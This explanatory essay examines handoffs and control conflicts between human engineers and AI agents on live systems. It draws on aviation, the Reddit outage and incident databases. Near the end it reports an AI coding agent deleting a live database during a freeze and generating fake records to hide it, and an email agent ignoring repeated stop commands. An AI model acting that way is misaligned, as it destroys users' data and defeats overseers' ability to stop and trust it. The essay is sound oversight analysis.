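The number of seconds a driver needs to take over does not carry over to work with AI agents. A driver who looks up can see most of what she needs for the next few moments, but an engineer who opens her laptop at 23:45 sees a ticket. To act safely, she has to find out what the agent changed over three hours, which of those changes are finished, and what it was about to do. The two and a half minutes that residents spent on each patient are a better guide to the time she needs, though she may well need longer.

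The factors that slow drivers down when they take over probably slow engineers down too. An engineer who is busy with another repair will respond later, a ringing phone will reach her sooner than a silent ticket, and a practice takeover should help with the real one. Zhang and colleagues recommend that car makers build longer-range sensors to give drivers more warning. Similarly, the shop's agent could warn the engineer when it has used 80 percent of its budget, while it can still finish a batch and switch the copying back on. A database move can usually pause between batches while the engineer reads a summary, an advantage over a car in motorway traffic, which can't pause for its driver. The designer has to reserve part of the budget for the handoff, because an agent that has used it all can't write a note.

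Remote ship operators are in a position between the driver's and the engineer's. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of ships that largely steer themselves while people ashore supervise. They found that operators' unsafe actions cluster in handovers and emergencies, based on mapping the operators' tasks rather than counting accidents. Some operators watch the ship and decide whether to take over, while others stand by until the system prompts them to. An on-call engineer usually stands by, so she gets no alert if the agent fails to recognise that it is in trouble.

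### What a person forgets by watching

Having the engineer watch the agent all the time prevents less dropped work than one might expect. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore has to handle the hardest moments after long periods of doing nothing.

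In those periods, people lose both their skill and their knowledge of what the system is doing. A person who has not switched the shop to its standby database for a year will do it slowly and with mistakes, even if she once knew the procedure well. An operator who runs a process by hand keeps track of its current state because each decision makes her check something and predict what will happen next. Watching doesn't require her to do either. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process before taking over, which an engineer woken by an alarm has no time to do.

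Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can read them, and much of what it did may be impossible to reconstruct later. It also keeps asking for approval, and users develop what several writers call approval fatigue, in which they keep clicking "approve" without paying much attention. Such a user has formally been involved at every step but may know little more about the state of the work than someone who was away.

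Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced software developers who oversee coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. They lost track even though they were skilled and at their desks, and an engineer who returns to a job after three hours starts out knowing even less about its current state.

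*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Much of it concerns chat assistants or essay writing, and some of the evidence on agents is users' accounts of their own experience. None of the studies it describes timed people as they took over a live system from an agent, or counted their errors afterwards. Bainbridge's mechanism very probably applies to agents, but nobody has measured how much skill an engineer loses in a month of supervising one.

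Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses that make the user think, staff rotation, training in the signs of fatigue, and procedures that maintain people's skills. In the shop, engineers could repair every fifth routine fault by hand while the agent stays in observe mode. These repairs would take longer, so a manager would be tempted to skip them on a busy evening. The choice of task also matters, because adding servers by hand every week would do little to prepare an engineer whose hardest job is switching to the standby database.

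### Friday and the missed meetings

The engineer may not be there when an agent hands work to her. If the agent needs her decision, it can wait, which leaves no one acting on the task, or it can decide alone and perhaps decide badly. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) ran into this problem in their own office at the University of Southern California, as they report in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (first published in 2002).

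Between June and December 2000, about ten members of a research group used a system called Electric Elves. Each had a software agent, named Friday, that rescheduled their meetings, ordered their lunch and volunteered them for presentations. Friday often had to work out whether its user would make a meeting on time. The user was the better judge, but could not always be reached.

The first version of Friday learned from examples when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, leaving colleagues in the meeting room without news. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday decided for itself if the user did not answer within five minutes. This ended the indefinite waits but caused new failures. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want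 to give. A third delayed one meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the annoyance to everyone else.

A single time limit could not have worked for all of Friday's questions. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their office computer and about an hour to answer one on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether they wanted to give a presentation.

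Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of transfers planned in advance. They write H(5)A for a strategy in which the human has control for up to five minutes and the agent then decides. A strategy may also include a step that gains time, written D. In HDA, Friday asks the user, postpones the meeting if the user doesn't reply, and decides alone only if there is still no reply.

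They score each strategy by taking the quality of the final decision, whoever makes it, subtracting the harm done by the delay up to that decision, and averaging over all the times at which the person might answer. Waiting five minutes and then acting scores well when the user and the agent decide about equally well, but very poorly when the user's decision is ten times better. The agent should take control back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the benefit of the person's better judgement. If the harm per minute and the person's chance of answering in the next minute are both constant, that comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to start waiting should keep waiting until the person answers.

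The later version of Friday planned with estimates of these quantities, and users could add their own rules, such as forbidding it to decide alone in the five minutes before a meeting. Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without being told to. Scerri and colleagues report that its decisions were consistently sensible, but they built the system themselves, and the worst that could happen in their office was a wrongly cancelled meeting.

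### How long should the agent wait?

In the shop, the agent has to choose between restarting the database and switching to the standby, and it has sent the question to the engineer's phone. Suppose her decision would avoid 4 more units of loss than the agent's, where a unit can be any measure of loss, such as a hundred lost orders. Each minute without a decision adds 0.5 units of loss. There is a 70 percent chance that she is available, in which case she answers at a rate of 0.2 per minute, or after five minutes on average. If she is not available, no answer will come.

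Consider whether a little more waiting pays. If she is available, the next minute brings an answer at a rate of 0.2, and the answer is worth 4, so waiting gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units a minute. The agent does not know whether she is available, so it must multiply 0.8 by the chance that she is. Waiting costs 0.5 a minute. It therefore pays while

0.8 × (chance that she is available) > 0.5,

that is, while the chance is above 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 percent.

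At the start, there is a 70 percent chance that the engineer is available, so the agent should wait. But her silence is evidence that she is away, so the chance falls as the silence continues. In 1,000 such outages, she would be available in 700. After one minute, she would have answered in 127 of those, leaving 873 silent cases. She would be available in 573 of them, or 65.6 percent.

| Minutes of silence | Available but silent | Not available | Chance that she is available | Gain from waiting, per minute |
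|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 70.0% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 573 | 300 | 65.6% | 0.53 |
| 1.7 | 500 | 300 | 62.5% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 384 | 300 | 56.2% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 258 | 300 | 46.2% | 0.37 |

The chance falls to 62.5 percent (500 ÷ 800) when 500 of the 700 engineers are still silent. The number still silent after t minutes is 700 × e^(−0.2t), which reaches 500 at t = ln(1.4) ÷ 0.2, or about 1.7 minutes. After that, waiting another minute does more harm than good. Because the chance can only keep falling, the agent should stop waiting and act.

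In this case, even the best time limit gains little, and a badly chosen one can lose far more. With a limit of 1.7 minutes, 200 of the 1,000 engineers answer in time, which gains 800 units, while the waiting loses about 750. The average gain over acting at once is 0.05 units per outage. Any limit longer than about 3.6 minutes is worse than not asking at all. A limit of five minutes loses 0.09 units per outage, and one of thirty minutes loses about 3.5.

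Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the best wait. If the engineer is certain to be available, waiting gains 0.8 a minute for as long as she is silent, so the agent should wait until she answers. This is Scerri and colleagues' case of constant cost and a constant chance of reply. A button marked "seen it, looking now" is therefore very useful, because one tap changes the best wait from 1.7 minutes to no fixed limit. She could still lose her connection after tapping it, so a long time limit remains sensible.

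The value of her decision matters just as much. If it is worth 10 units more than the agent's, the agent should wait 9.7 minutes. If it is worth less than about 3.6 units more, the agent should act immediately, even though she would decide better. The cost of delay may also rise over time, as when customers go elsewhere. If it starts at 0.5 a minute and grows by 0.1 every minute, the agent should act after three minutes even if she is certainly available, because waiting then costs 0.8 a minute, as much as it gains.

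The agent may also be able to reduce the cost of delay, a step Scerri and colleagues call D. Suppose it can put new customers in a queue, which cuts that cost from 0.5 to 0.1 a minute. It is then worth waiting 14 minutes for the engineer. The queue is worth setting up if the queue itself costs less than about 1.8 units. Steps like this suit an agent well because they are easy to reverse and leave the difficult decision to the engineer.

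The 4 is the weakest number in the calculation. A company can estimate how often and how fast its engineers answer from its records of past alarms, but the value of a person's judgement over an agent's is much harder to measure. Scerri and colleagues assumed that a user who answered would answer correctly, and Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to doubt that here. An engineer who has mostly watched for months and has just been woken by the question may need to spend some time reading before her decision is worth 4 units more than the agent's.

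Some actions should be excluded from this calculation. If a repair could destroy the order table, for example, the agent's owners may reasonably forbid it to act alone however long it goes without an answer, much as Friday's users could forbid certain decisions. The agent then needs to ask somebody else. Suppose that after 1.7 minutes it also asks a colleague who is 90 percent likely to be available, and who otherwise answers as fast and decides as well as the engineer. By the same arithmetic, the colleague alone justifies waiting up to 8.4 minutes, after which the agent should ask a third person.

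When the agent stops waiting and acts, it takes the task back, which is also a handoff. In 500 of the 800 silent cases the engineer is available and may be reading the question. In about 90 of those 500 she answers within the next minute. If her answer still triggers an action, the agent restarts the database while she switches the shop to the standby. The agent should withdraw the question before it acts, so that her "switch to standby" button stops working and her screen shows the restart instead.

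## How do two sensible actions duplicate or cancel each other?

If the agent withdraws its question before it restarts the database, the engineer's late answer can't conflict with the restart. But most conflicts start when the engineer and the agent notice the same fault and each picks a reasonable remedy without knowing what the other has picked.

### Adding the same servers twice

On a quiet weekday the shop needs ten servers, but four have crashed and only six are running. The engineer and the agent read that count in the same minute and each add four, so the shop has fourteen. Each then sees four too many and removes four, which returns the count to six. This cycle could keep repeating, although either of them acting alone would have fixed the problem on the first attempt.

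The error is the number of servers minus ten, so it starts at −4. In each round, the engineer corrects a fraction *a* of the error and the agent corrects a fraction *b*. Because both work from the same reading, their corrections add up:

new error = old error × (1 − (a + b))

In the example, both fractions are 1, so each round multiplies the error by −1 and the error alternates between −4 and +4. Other fractions give different results (a real count would round to whole servers).

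| Fraction each corrects | Sum | Error multiplied by | Servers, round by round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6, 8, 9, 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 6, 10, 10, 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 6, 12, 9, 10.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 6, 14, 6, 14 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 6, 16, 1, 23.5 |

The count swings from one side of ten to the other when the sum exceeds 1, and the swings grow when it exceeds 2. Two controllers that never correct more than the full error can't push the sum past 2. It can pass 2 if each adds a quarter more than necessary to be safe, as in the last row, or if there is a third controller. Large online services often have an autoscaler, an ordinary program that adds and removes servers as the load changes. If the engineer, the agent and the autoscaler each add four, the shop has eighteen. If each then orders the removal of eight to get back to ten, the orders total 24 servers, more than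 the shop has.

Halving each correction would solve the problem while both controllers are active, but if the engineer then goes home, the agent alone needs several rounds to make a correction it could have made in one. Taking turns works better, because if the agent reads the count after the engineer's four servers have arrived, it finds ten servers and adds none.

But a new server takes time to start, so the agent can act minutes after the engineer and still read six. AWS's *Step and simple scaling policies for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, the documentation for Amazon's cloud autoscaler, describes a remedy. When the autoscaler works out how many more servers to order, it counts those that are still starting. In one example, ten servers are running and an eleventh is starting when the load rises to a level that calls for thirteen. The autoscaler orders two more instead of three. It bases this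 on the number of servers requested, which people can also change by hand, so an engineer's order should count too. If she starts four servers by some other route, the autoscaler may not count them.

AWS also advises leaving a wide margin between the levels at which an autoscaler adds and removes servers, to avoid "flapping", an endless loop of adding and removing. If the engineer and the agent added servers below eight and removed them only above fifteen, the shop would stay at fourteen, which wastes some money but keeps the pages fast.

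Duplication also depends on the form of the command. AWS lets customers either change the number of servers by an amount or set it to an exact value. If the engineer and the agent both send "set to 10", the shop gets ten servers, regardless of who goes first or how often they send it. Setting an exact value also helps when the agent's command succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent sends it again. A second "add 4" would raise the total from ten to fourteen, while a second "set to 10" would change nothing.

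"Set to 10" is safer than "add 4" only when the engineer and the agent are responding to the same need. Suppose the shop has six servers running and needs four more to replace the ones that crashed, plus another four because it is about to email customers a discount code. If the engineer and the agent each add four, the shop gets the fourteen it needs. If each sends "set to 10", it will be four short when the emails arrive. During an outage, a person and an agent are usually responding to the same alarm, so setting the value is the better default.

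### When the targets differ

So far the engineer and the agent have agreed that the shop needs ten servers. But six of the ten run on one physical machine, and its disk is failing. The engineer wants to empty, or "drain," the machine so she can replace the disk. Her target for the next twenty minutes is four servers, while the agent's is still ten.

If each closes a quarter of the gap to its own target in every round, then

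change in the count = 0.25 × (4 − count) + 0.25 × (10 − count)

Starting from ten, the server count falls by 1.5 in the first round and by less in each round after that. It settles at seven, where the engineer removes servers as fast as the agent adds them. Three servers are still running on the faulty machine, so she can't replace the disk, and the shop has three fewer servers than its customers need. Neither the engineer nor the agent has reached their target, so both keep working.

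In general, the count settles at an average of the two targets, weighted by how strongly each controller corrects. If the agent corrected three times as strongly as the engineer, the count would settle at 8.5. Correcting more often has a similar effect. In the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services across many machines, *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives fifteen seconds as the default interval between the autoscaler's checks. An engineer who checks every five minutes makes one correction for every twenty of the autoscaler's, so the count would be at or near the autoscaler's target almost all the time.

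With "set" commands, the count jumps between four and ten depending on who wrote last, instead of settling in between. That is easy to notice. A steady seven is harder to spot because the graph is flat and only the log shows that servers are constantly starting and stopping. The count also stays at seven only while both of them keep acting. If the engineer stops to take a phone call, the count climbs back towards ten, and the new servers may start on the machine she is about to open.

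### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 from Taipei was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with 271 people on board. The first officer was flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered a lever that put the automation into go-around mode, which abandons the landing and climbs. The engines sped up and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The captain told the first officer to disengage the mode and correct the descent, so the first officer pushed the control wheel forward. Thirteen seconds after he triggered the lever, the crew engaged both autopilots with go-around mode still active. The cockpit recording contains no clear mention of a decision to do so.

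The first officer was now trying to land while the autopilots were set to climb. Two surfaces on the tail raise or lower the nose: the elevators, which are hinged flaps, and the stabiliser, the larger surface in front of them, which can also tilt. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the design let a pilot take over the elevators by pushing hard enough on the wheel, but left the autopilot in control of the stabiliser. As the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser to raise it and keep the aircraft on its programmed path. In about 18 seconds the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

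The aircraft still descended towards the runway because the elevators were holding the nose down against the stabiliser. The first officer felt strong resistance in the wheel and kept pushing, as the captain had instructed. At about 550 feet, the stall protection system detected that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle and increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took the controls and soon decided to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled. A hundred seconds after the first officer had triggered the lever, it crashed beside the runway, killing 264 people.

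The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors, including poor coordination between the pilots, the captain's late takeover and the crew's limited understanding of the automation. Several others concerned the design. The aircraft had no warning for opposing inputs. During development, Airbus had included a sound that played whenever the stabiliser moved. British regulators asked for less of it during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it entirely for flight with the autopilot in command. That left two position indicators and two turning wheels on the console between the pilots. These were not always in the pilots' view, and the cockpit was dark.

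Pilots of similar Airbus aircraft had the same kind of conflict with the automation in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, above 400 feet, if a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. Since Airbus had not made it mandatory, China Airlines decided to install it when a flight control computer next needed repair, and none did before the accident. The Commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of the dangerous state.

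As with the seven servers, the variable that mattered to both sides looked acceptable while their opposing actions grew. With AI agents, the problem most likely to recur is the partial override, in which a person takes over one means of control while the machine keeps pursuing its goal through another. The engineer might lock the shop at four servers by hand. The agent, instructed to keep pages fast, might respond by sending most customers to a second data centre and serving stored copies of pages for longer. The pages would load quickly, and she might not discover until the next day that customers had been seeing out-of-date prices. It would be safer if her takeover suspended the agent's whole goal of keeping pages fast, just as the modification let a pilot's push disconnect the whole autopilot. Unlike a pilot, the engineer feels no resistance when she types a command, but she usually has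 much more than a hundred seconds, and she can halt most software while she works out what is going on.

### Changes that disappear

One controller can also erase the other's work without disagreeing with it. The shop keeps its routing rules and its time limits for payments in a single file. At 21:10 the engineer and the agent each open a copy. The agent changes a routing rule and saves at 21:12. The engineer lengthens a time limit and saves at 21:15. Her copy still contains the old routing rule, so her save overwrites the agent's change, although she never touched that line and may not know anyone had edited it.

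Database engineers call this a lost update, and they solved it decades ago for ordinary databases. *Position* (2026) argues that systems of several AI agents need the same protections, adapted for agents because they respond slowly, work through ordinary language and don't follow specifications perfectly. It also describes a case in which nothing gets erased. One agent reads a plan, another corrects it, and the first keeps working from the uncorrected version.

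*S-Bus* (2026), a paper on a system for coordinating agents, reports a test in which four agents wrote to the same stored value at the same time and the last write replaced the others. In all 20 trials, agents overwrote each other's work without any sign that it had happened. The researchers arranged the collisions, so the test doesn't measure how often they happen in practice. But it suggests that agents are unlikely to notice the loss by themselves when the software doesn't check for it.

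Even well-designed software can undo a person's change as part of its normal behaviour. Kubernetes users often keep a file that describes how a service should be set up, including how many copies of it to run. Suppose the file specifies ten copies and someone reduces them to four by hand. The next time anyone applies the file, perhaps to change something unrelated, the service goes back to ten. Kubernetes' *Add recommendation for Deployment when HPA is enabled* warns about this and advises leaving the number out of the file if an autoscaler manages it.

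An approval can go out of date in the same way. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this a stale approval, a decision that was right when the agent asked for it but wrong by the time the agent acted. At 21:10 the engineer approves the agent's request to restart the database, because the standby can serve customers during the restart. At 21:13 she takes the standby offline to repair it. At 21:16 the agent finishes its preparations and restarts the database with her approval, leaving the shop with no database. The paper proposes that the software either preserve the conditions behind an approval or check them again just before the action.

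### Reddit's outage

On 11 August 2016, the discussion site Reddit was down for about an hour and a half and then slow for another hour and a half. According to *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, a summary that quotes the company's explanation, engineers were upgrading ZooKeeper, which stored information about the health of Reddit's servers. The autoscaler relied on that information, so the engineers first turned the autoscaler off by manually changing a setting.

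The package manager, which installs software and maintains its settings, detected a manual change and reversed it. The autoscaler started again, read the partly migrated data and shut down many healthy servers in 16 seconds, including those that ran the website and those that held its cache, the store of recently used data that keeps the site fast. Restoring the servers ended the outage, but the site was slow until the cache refilled.

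The Register's *reddit explains outage* (2016) gives a different version, in which the engineers switched off ZooKeeper itself and the package manager switched it back on. The autoscaler version is more likely because it matches the passage the summary quotes from Reddit's explanation, in which the autoscaler reads the partial data and terminates the servers.

The engineers sensibly switched off the autoscaler before the upgrade, but the package manager controlled that setting and turned the autoscaler back on. Like an engineer whose paused agent resumes on a timer, they had good reason to believe that it was still off. The package manager applied its rule correctly, and so did the autoscaler, given its data. Making the change through the package manager would have prevented the outage, and a limit on how many servers the autoscaler could remove at once would have made it smaller. More generally,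 it helps if each setting has a single owner.

### Which change worked?

Simultaneous changes also make a fault harder to understand. In the shop's first outage, the engineer credited her database restart with the recovery, although the agent had moved half of the customers elsewhere in the same minute. Either change alone may have fixed the fault, or it may have taken both. The fault may also have cleared without either change, if traffic was falling because customers were going to bed.

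The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct repair, can be worse. Suppose payments are failing because of a faulty new version of the checkout software. The engineer correctly restores the old version. At the same moment the agent adds servers, and their extra connections overwhelm the database, so payments keep failing. The engineer concludes that the checkout software was not the problem, looks for another cause, and may even reinstall the faulty version.

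Suppose that before the test she thought there was a 50 percent chance that the new version was at fault, and that if it was, restoring the old one would certainly work unless somebody interfered. If she knows she is alone, continued failure rules out the new version. But suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a change by the agent hides the improvement. In 100 such outages, the new version is at fault in 50, and she sees no improvement in 15 of those. She also sees none in the 50 where the fault lies elsewhere. The new version is therefore at fault in 15 of the 65 outages where she sees no improvement, or 23 percent. If she doesn't know that the agent is making changes, she will wrongly rule out the new version in those 15.

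Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter on finding faults in large online services, advises engineers to choose tests that separate one group of explanations from another, and warns that a test can change the system in ways that affect later results. It also suggests looking at whatever changed most recently, which works only if the engineer can see all the changes. If the agent's actions go into a separate log, she will look through her colleagues' recent changes and miss the agent's. With a single timestamped list of everyone's changes, she can see that two were made at the same time, though the list won't show which effects came from which change.

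She could then undo the changes one at a time, though not necessarily straight away. Google also tells engineers to get the service working before they look for the cause, and trying two remedies at once is often the fastest way to do that. The engineer and the agent can reasonably both act while customers are losing orders, provided they record what they did and can reverse it. Someone still has to find out which change worked once things are quiet. Otherwise the database restart will go into the incident record as the cure for slow pages, and an agent that consults old records may restart the database the next time pages are slow.

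### An agent that reasons about causes

Neither Nagoya nor the Reddit outage involved an AI agent. The autopilot, the package manager and the autoscaler followed fixed rules and could not find out why a person had done something, as an agent built on a language model sometimes can. In the package manager's place, such an agent might have read the upgrade plan, seen that an engineer had switched off the autoscaler that afternoon, and left the setting alone or asked about it.

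Ordinary software for preventing collisions treats any change to something a program has read as a possible conflict, and may make the program start over. An agent that has read fifty files and worked for ten minutes could lose all that work, even though most changes, such as a new line in a log file it looked at earlier, don't affect its plan. In *CoAgent* (2026), a design for coordinating several AI agents, the language model judges whether a change undermines something the plan depends on, and redoes only the steps that relied on the old value. This should also help an agent adjust to changes made by a person. But the software can't identify which of the engineer's own steps are out of date, because much of what she relies on is in her head.

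Reasoning can also make a collision worse. If something keeps reducing the number of servers from ten to four, an ordinary autoscaler keeps adding servers, which the engineer can predict. An agent may instead investigate why the servers keep disappearing, find the script the engineer is using to drain the faulty machine, and stop it. That would be a good response if the script were a fault, but the agent doesn't know that the engineer started it on purpose. A more capable agent without that information would only find the script sooner.

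The engineer and the agent can still duplicate or cancel each other's work even if they know about each other. Say the shop has fourteen servers, four more than it needs, and each knows that the other also added four. If both leave the surplus for the other to remove, the shop stays at fourteen, and if both remove it, the shop is back at six. If each independently removes the surplus with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one does so is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. A rule agreed in advance, such as that the agent always removes surplus servers and the engineer never does, ensures that exactly one acts, as long as both follow it.

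Google applies a rule of this kind to people: only the operations team changes the system during an incident. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes an invented outage in which an engineer named Malcolm tries out an idea on the last working servers without telling Mary, who is in charge of the repair. The servers restart and then fail. Google calls this freelancing and points out that everyone in the story was doing their job as they saw it. In the shop, an alarm starts the agent and wakes the engineer at the same moment. Unless someone has given the agent a part in the repair, it is in the same position as Malcolm from its first command.

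## What has gone wrong where AI agents work on live systems?

An agent can do what Malcolm did only if it can change the system. Many companies that use agents during outages have not given them that access. Their agents read logs and measurements and suggest a cause, and a person makes the repair.

### How far agents act on their own

Krafton, which publishes the game PUBG, limits its agents to this kind of help. They search for causes, draft instructions and write the weekly handover notes for on-call engineers. "AI can still make wrong judgments during incidents," Krafton engineer Junghun Kim told a conference in June 2026, according to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. He considers critical actions that are hard to reverse too risky for an agent. Krafton's average repair time has fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, but Kim credits the response system the company built, not the AI. The Swedish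 payments company Getswish is still organizing its incident reports and instructions, partly so that an agent can use them later.

The Amazon team that runs the servers behind Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, lets an agent do most of the work of investigating incidents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Within fourteen minutes the agent had written a diagnosis and recommended a next step, and the engineer only had to choose what to do. Of the commands this agent sends to other software, 96.9 percent only read data. The agent runs on Kiro, so the team is also describing its own product.

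*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, sets out Google's five levels of automation, from fully manual work to an agent that manages an entire incident. At the third level, the agent can carry out a change once a person approves it. At the fourth, it acts without approval, but only in well-defined cases and within fixed limits. Google starts its agents with human approval and gives them more freedom as they prove reliable. Its AI Alert system can read data but not change anything, and has about two minutes to add context to an alarm before a person sees it. A separate system, AI Operator, can make changes that limit the damage.

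Papapanagiotou and colleagues also argue that trying to preserve engineers' manual repair skills is counterproductive, and that engineers should design the limits within which agents work. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, want people to keep practising. One reason to side with Mitchell and colleagues for now is that, at every level of Google's own scale below the highest, unfamiliar faults still go to a person, and she needs manual skill most for those faults.

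The largest figures come from companies that sell the agents, and nobody independent has checked them. Itiel Shwartz, a co-founder of Komodor, says in TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* that the company's product solves about 30 percent of cases alone and informs a person afterwards. On 19 November 2026 ResolveAI launched a product that receives alarms in place of the on-call engineer and wakes the engineer only if it needs help. The company claims that it handles up to 80 percent of alarms without a person. A Salesforce team quoted in the announcement reports more than 70 percent in the first weeks of a trial. These percentages count alarms that the product closed, and many alarms need no repair, so they don't show how often it repaired something.

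ResolveAI's product takes over only the types of alarm it handled well in a trial alongside the engineers. The paging system, which sends the alarms, keeps its old time limits as a backstop, so an alarm goes to a person if the agent doesn't respond in time. Friday did the reverse, taking over when its user didn't respond. The time limits catch an agent that has crashed, but not one that has confidently closed a real alarm.

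Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, quotes Boris Tane's argument for on-call AI agents. Tane wants agents to respond first and call a person only for something new. He founded a company on this idea, but even he expects most teams won't do it. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, regards an on-call agent as another form of automatic control, built from what may be the most complex software people have ever made.

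Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that 62 percent often rely on agents to find out why a system broke, and more than half have no way of measuring whether the agents are right. Most find that agents help them notice problems sooner, but 14 percent say that recovery has become slower. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, finds language models excellent at reading logs but still prone to mistake correlation for cause. In the shop, such an agent could easily credit the wrong change with ending an outage.

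Thirty-eight percent of those surveyed said their organisation had not decided who owns an agent that misbehaves. The owner could be the team that built the model, the team that runs the servers, or the security team. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and sends thousands of requests a minute, the engineers may see a slow system while the security team sees an attack, and each may leave the agent to the other. A similar gap in responsibility kept the blast furnace signal broken.

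### What 695 incident reports contain

Wang and colleagues assembled the largest collection of failures between people and agents. They started with 3,754 records from two public repositories, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, as of June 2026. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure had not arisen between the agent and people.

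To estimate how much the search had missed, they then checked 280 randomly chosen records that it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or roughly a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category.

Two of the researchers developed the categories by describing what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouping the descriptions, and revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They also recorded whether the person was involved in each of the agent's actions (low autonomy) or only at some points, with the agent working alone in between (high autonomy). To check their consistency, both coded the same 139 incidents separately, and they agreed well.

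| Failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility: people can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control: people can't easily pause, redirect or restrict it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
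| The agent goes beyond what the person thought they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| People see the problem but have no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or take over doesn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| People can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over time | 56 | 43 | 13 |
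| Permissions granted for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| People come to depend on the agent in unhealthy ways | 54 | 49 | 5 |

The counts add up to far more than 695 because one incident can involve several failures.

The 42 failed interventions are 6 percent of the recorded cases, but Wang and colleagues rule out treating shares like this as failure rates. The repositories record failures that became public, so the figure doesn't measure how often a takeover succeeds. They probably also contain too many severe cases, consumer products and stories from the English-language press, and too few failures that a company caught internally.

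Even comparing two rows can mislead. Suppose that last year there were 100 cases of an agent ignoring a stop command and 10,000 of a person being unable to see what an agent was doing. If the press reported one in ten of the first kind and one in a thousand of the second, the repository would contain ten of each, although the second kind was a hundred times as common.

Differences in timing also distort the comparison between low and high autonomy. The incidents date from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones happened in the later years, when the systems were also more capable and journalists may have chosen different stories to cover.

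The study also counts chatbots and smart speakers as agents, so its 42 failed interventions include one involving a companion chatbot that kept making sexual advances after its users objected. Only a small part of the collection concerns the kind of live systems that engineers repair. The twelve categories describe agents that people can't see, restrict or stop, but none describes a person and an agent changing the same thing at once.

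### Unclear authority or a broken limit?

In the best-known cases, people mostly knew who was supposed to decide. The software let the agent do something else.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had put the project under a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted his live database. It also generated fake user records to hide its mistake, according to The Stack. The limit was clear, and Lemkin had the authority to set it. But he set it by typing an instruction, the same way he gave the agent its tasks, so the agent lost the authority to change the database but kept the technical permission to do so. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, whereas it can't cross a real barrier.

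The agent later wrote that it had deleted the database without permission during an active freeze. This apparent confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the agent wrote it when the freeze and the deletion were both being discussed. We can't tell from it whether the freeze influenced the agent's output just before the deletion, or whether the instruction was still in its context.

A director of alignment research at Meta was using an agent that ran on OpenClaw, a system for personal AI agents, when the agent began deleting the email in her inbox. She told it to stop several times from her phone, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to shut down the program, and by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Again the authority was clear, because it was her inbox. The handoff failed at the release step, one of its five steps, because she had no stop command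 that acted on the program and could only add messages to the conversation.

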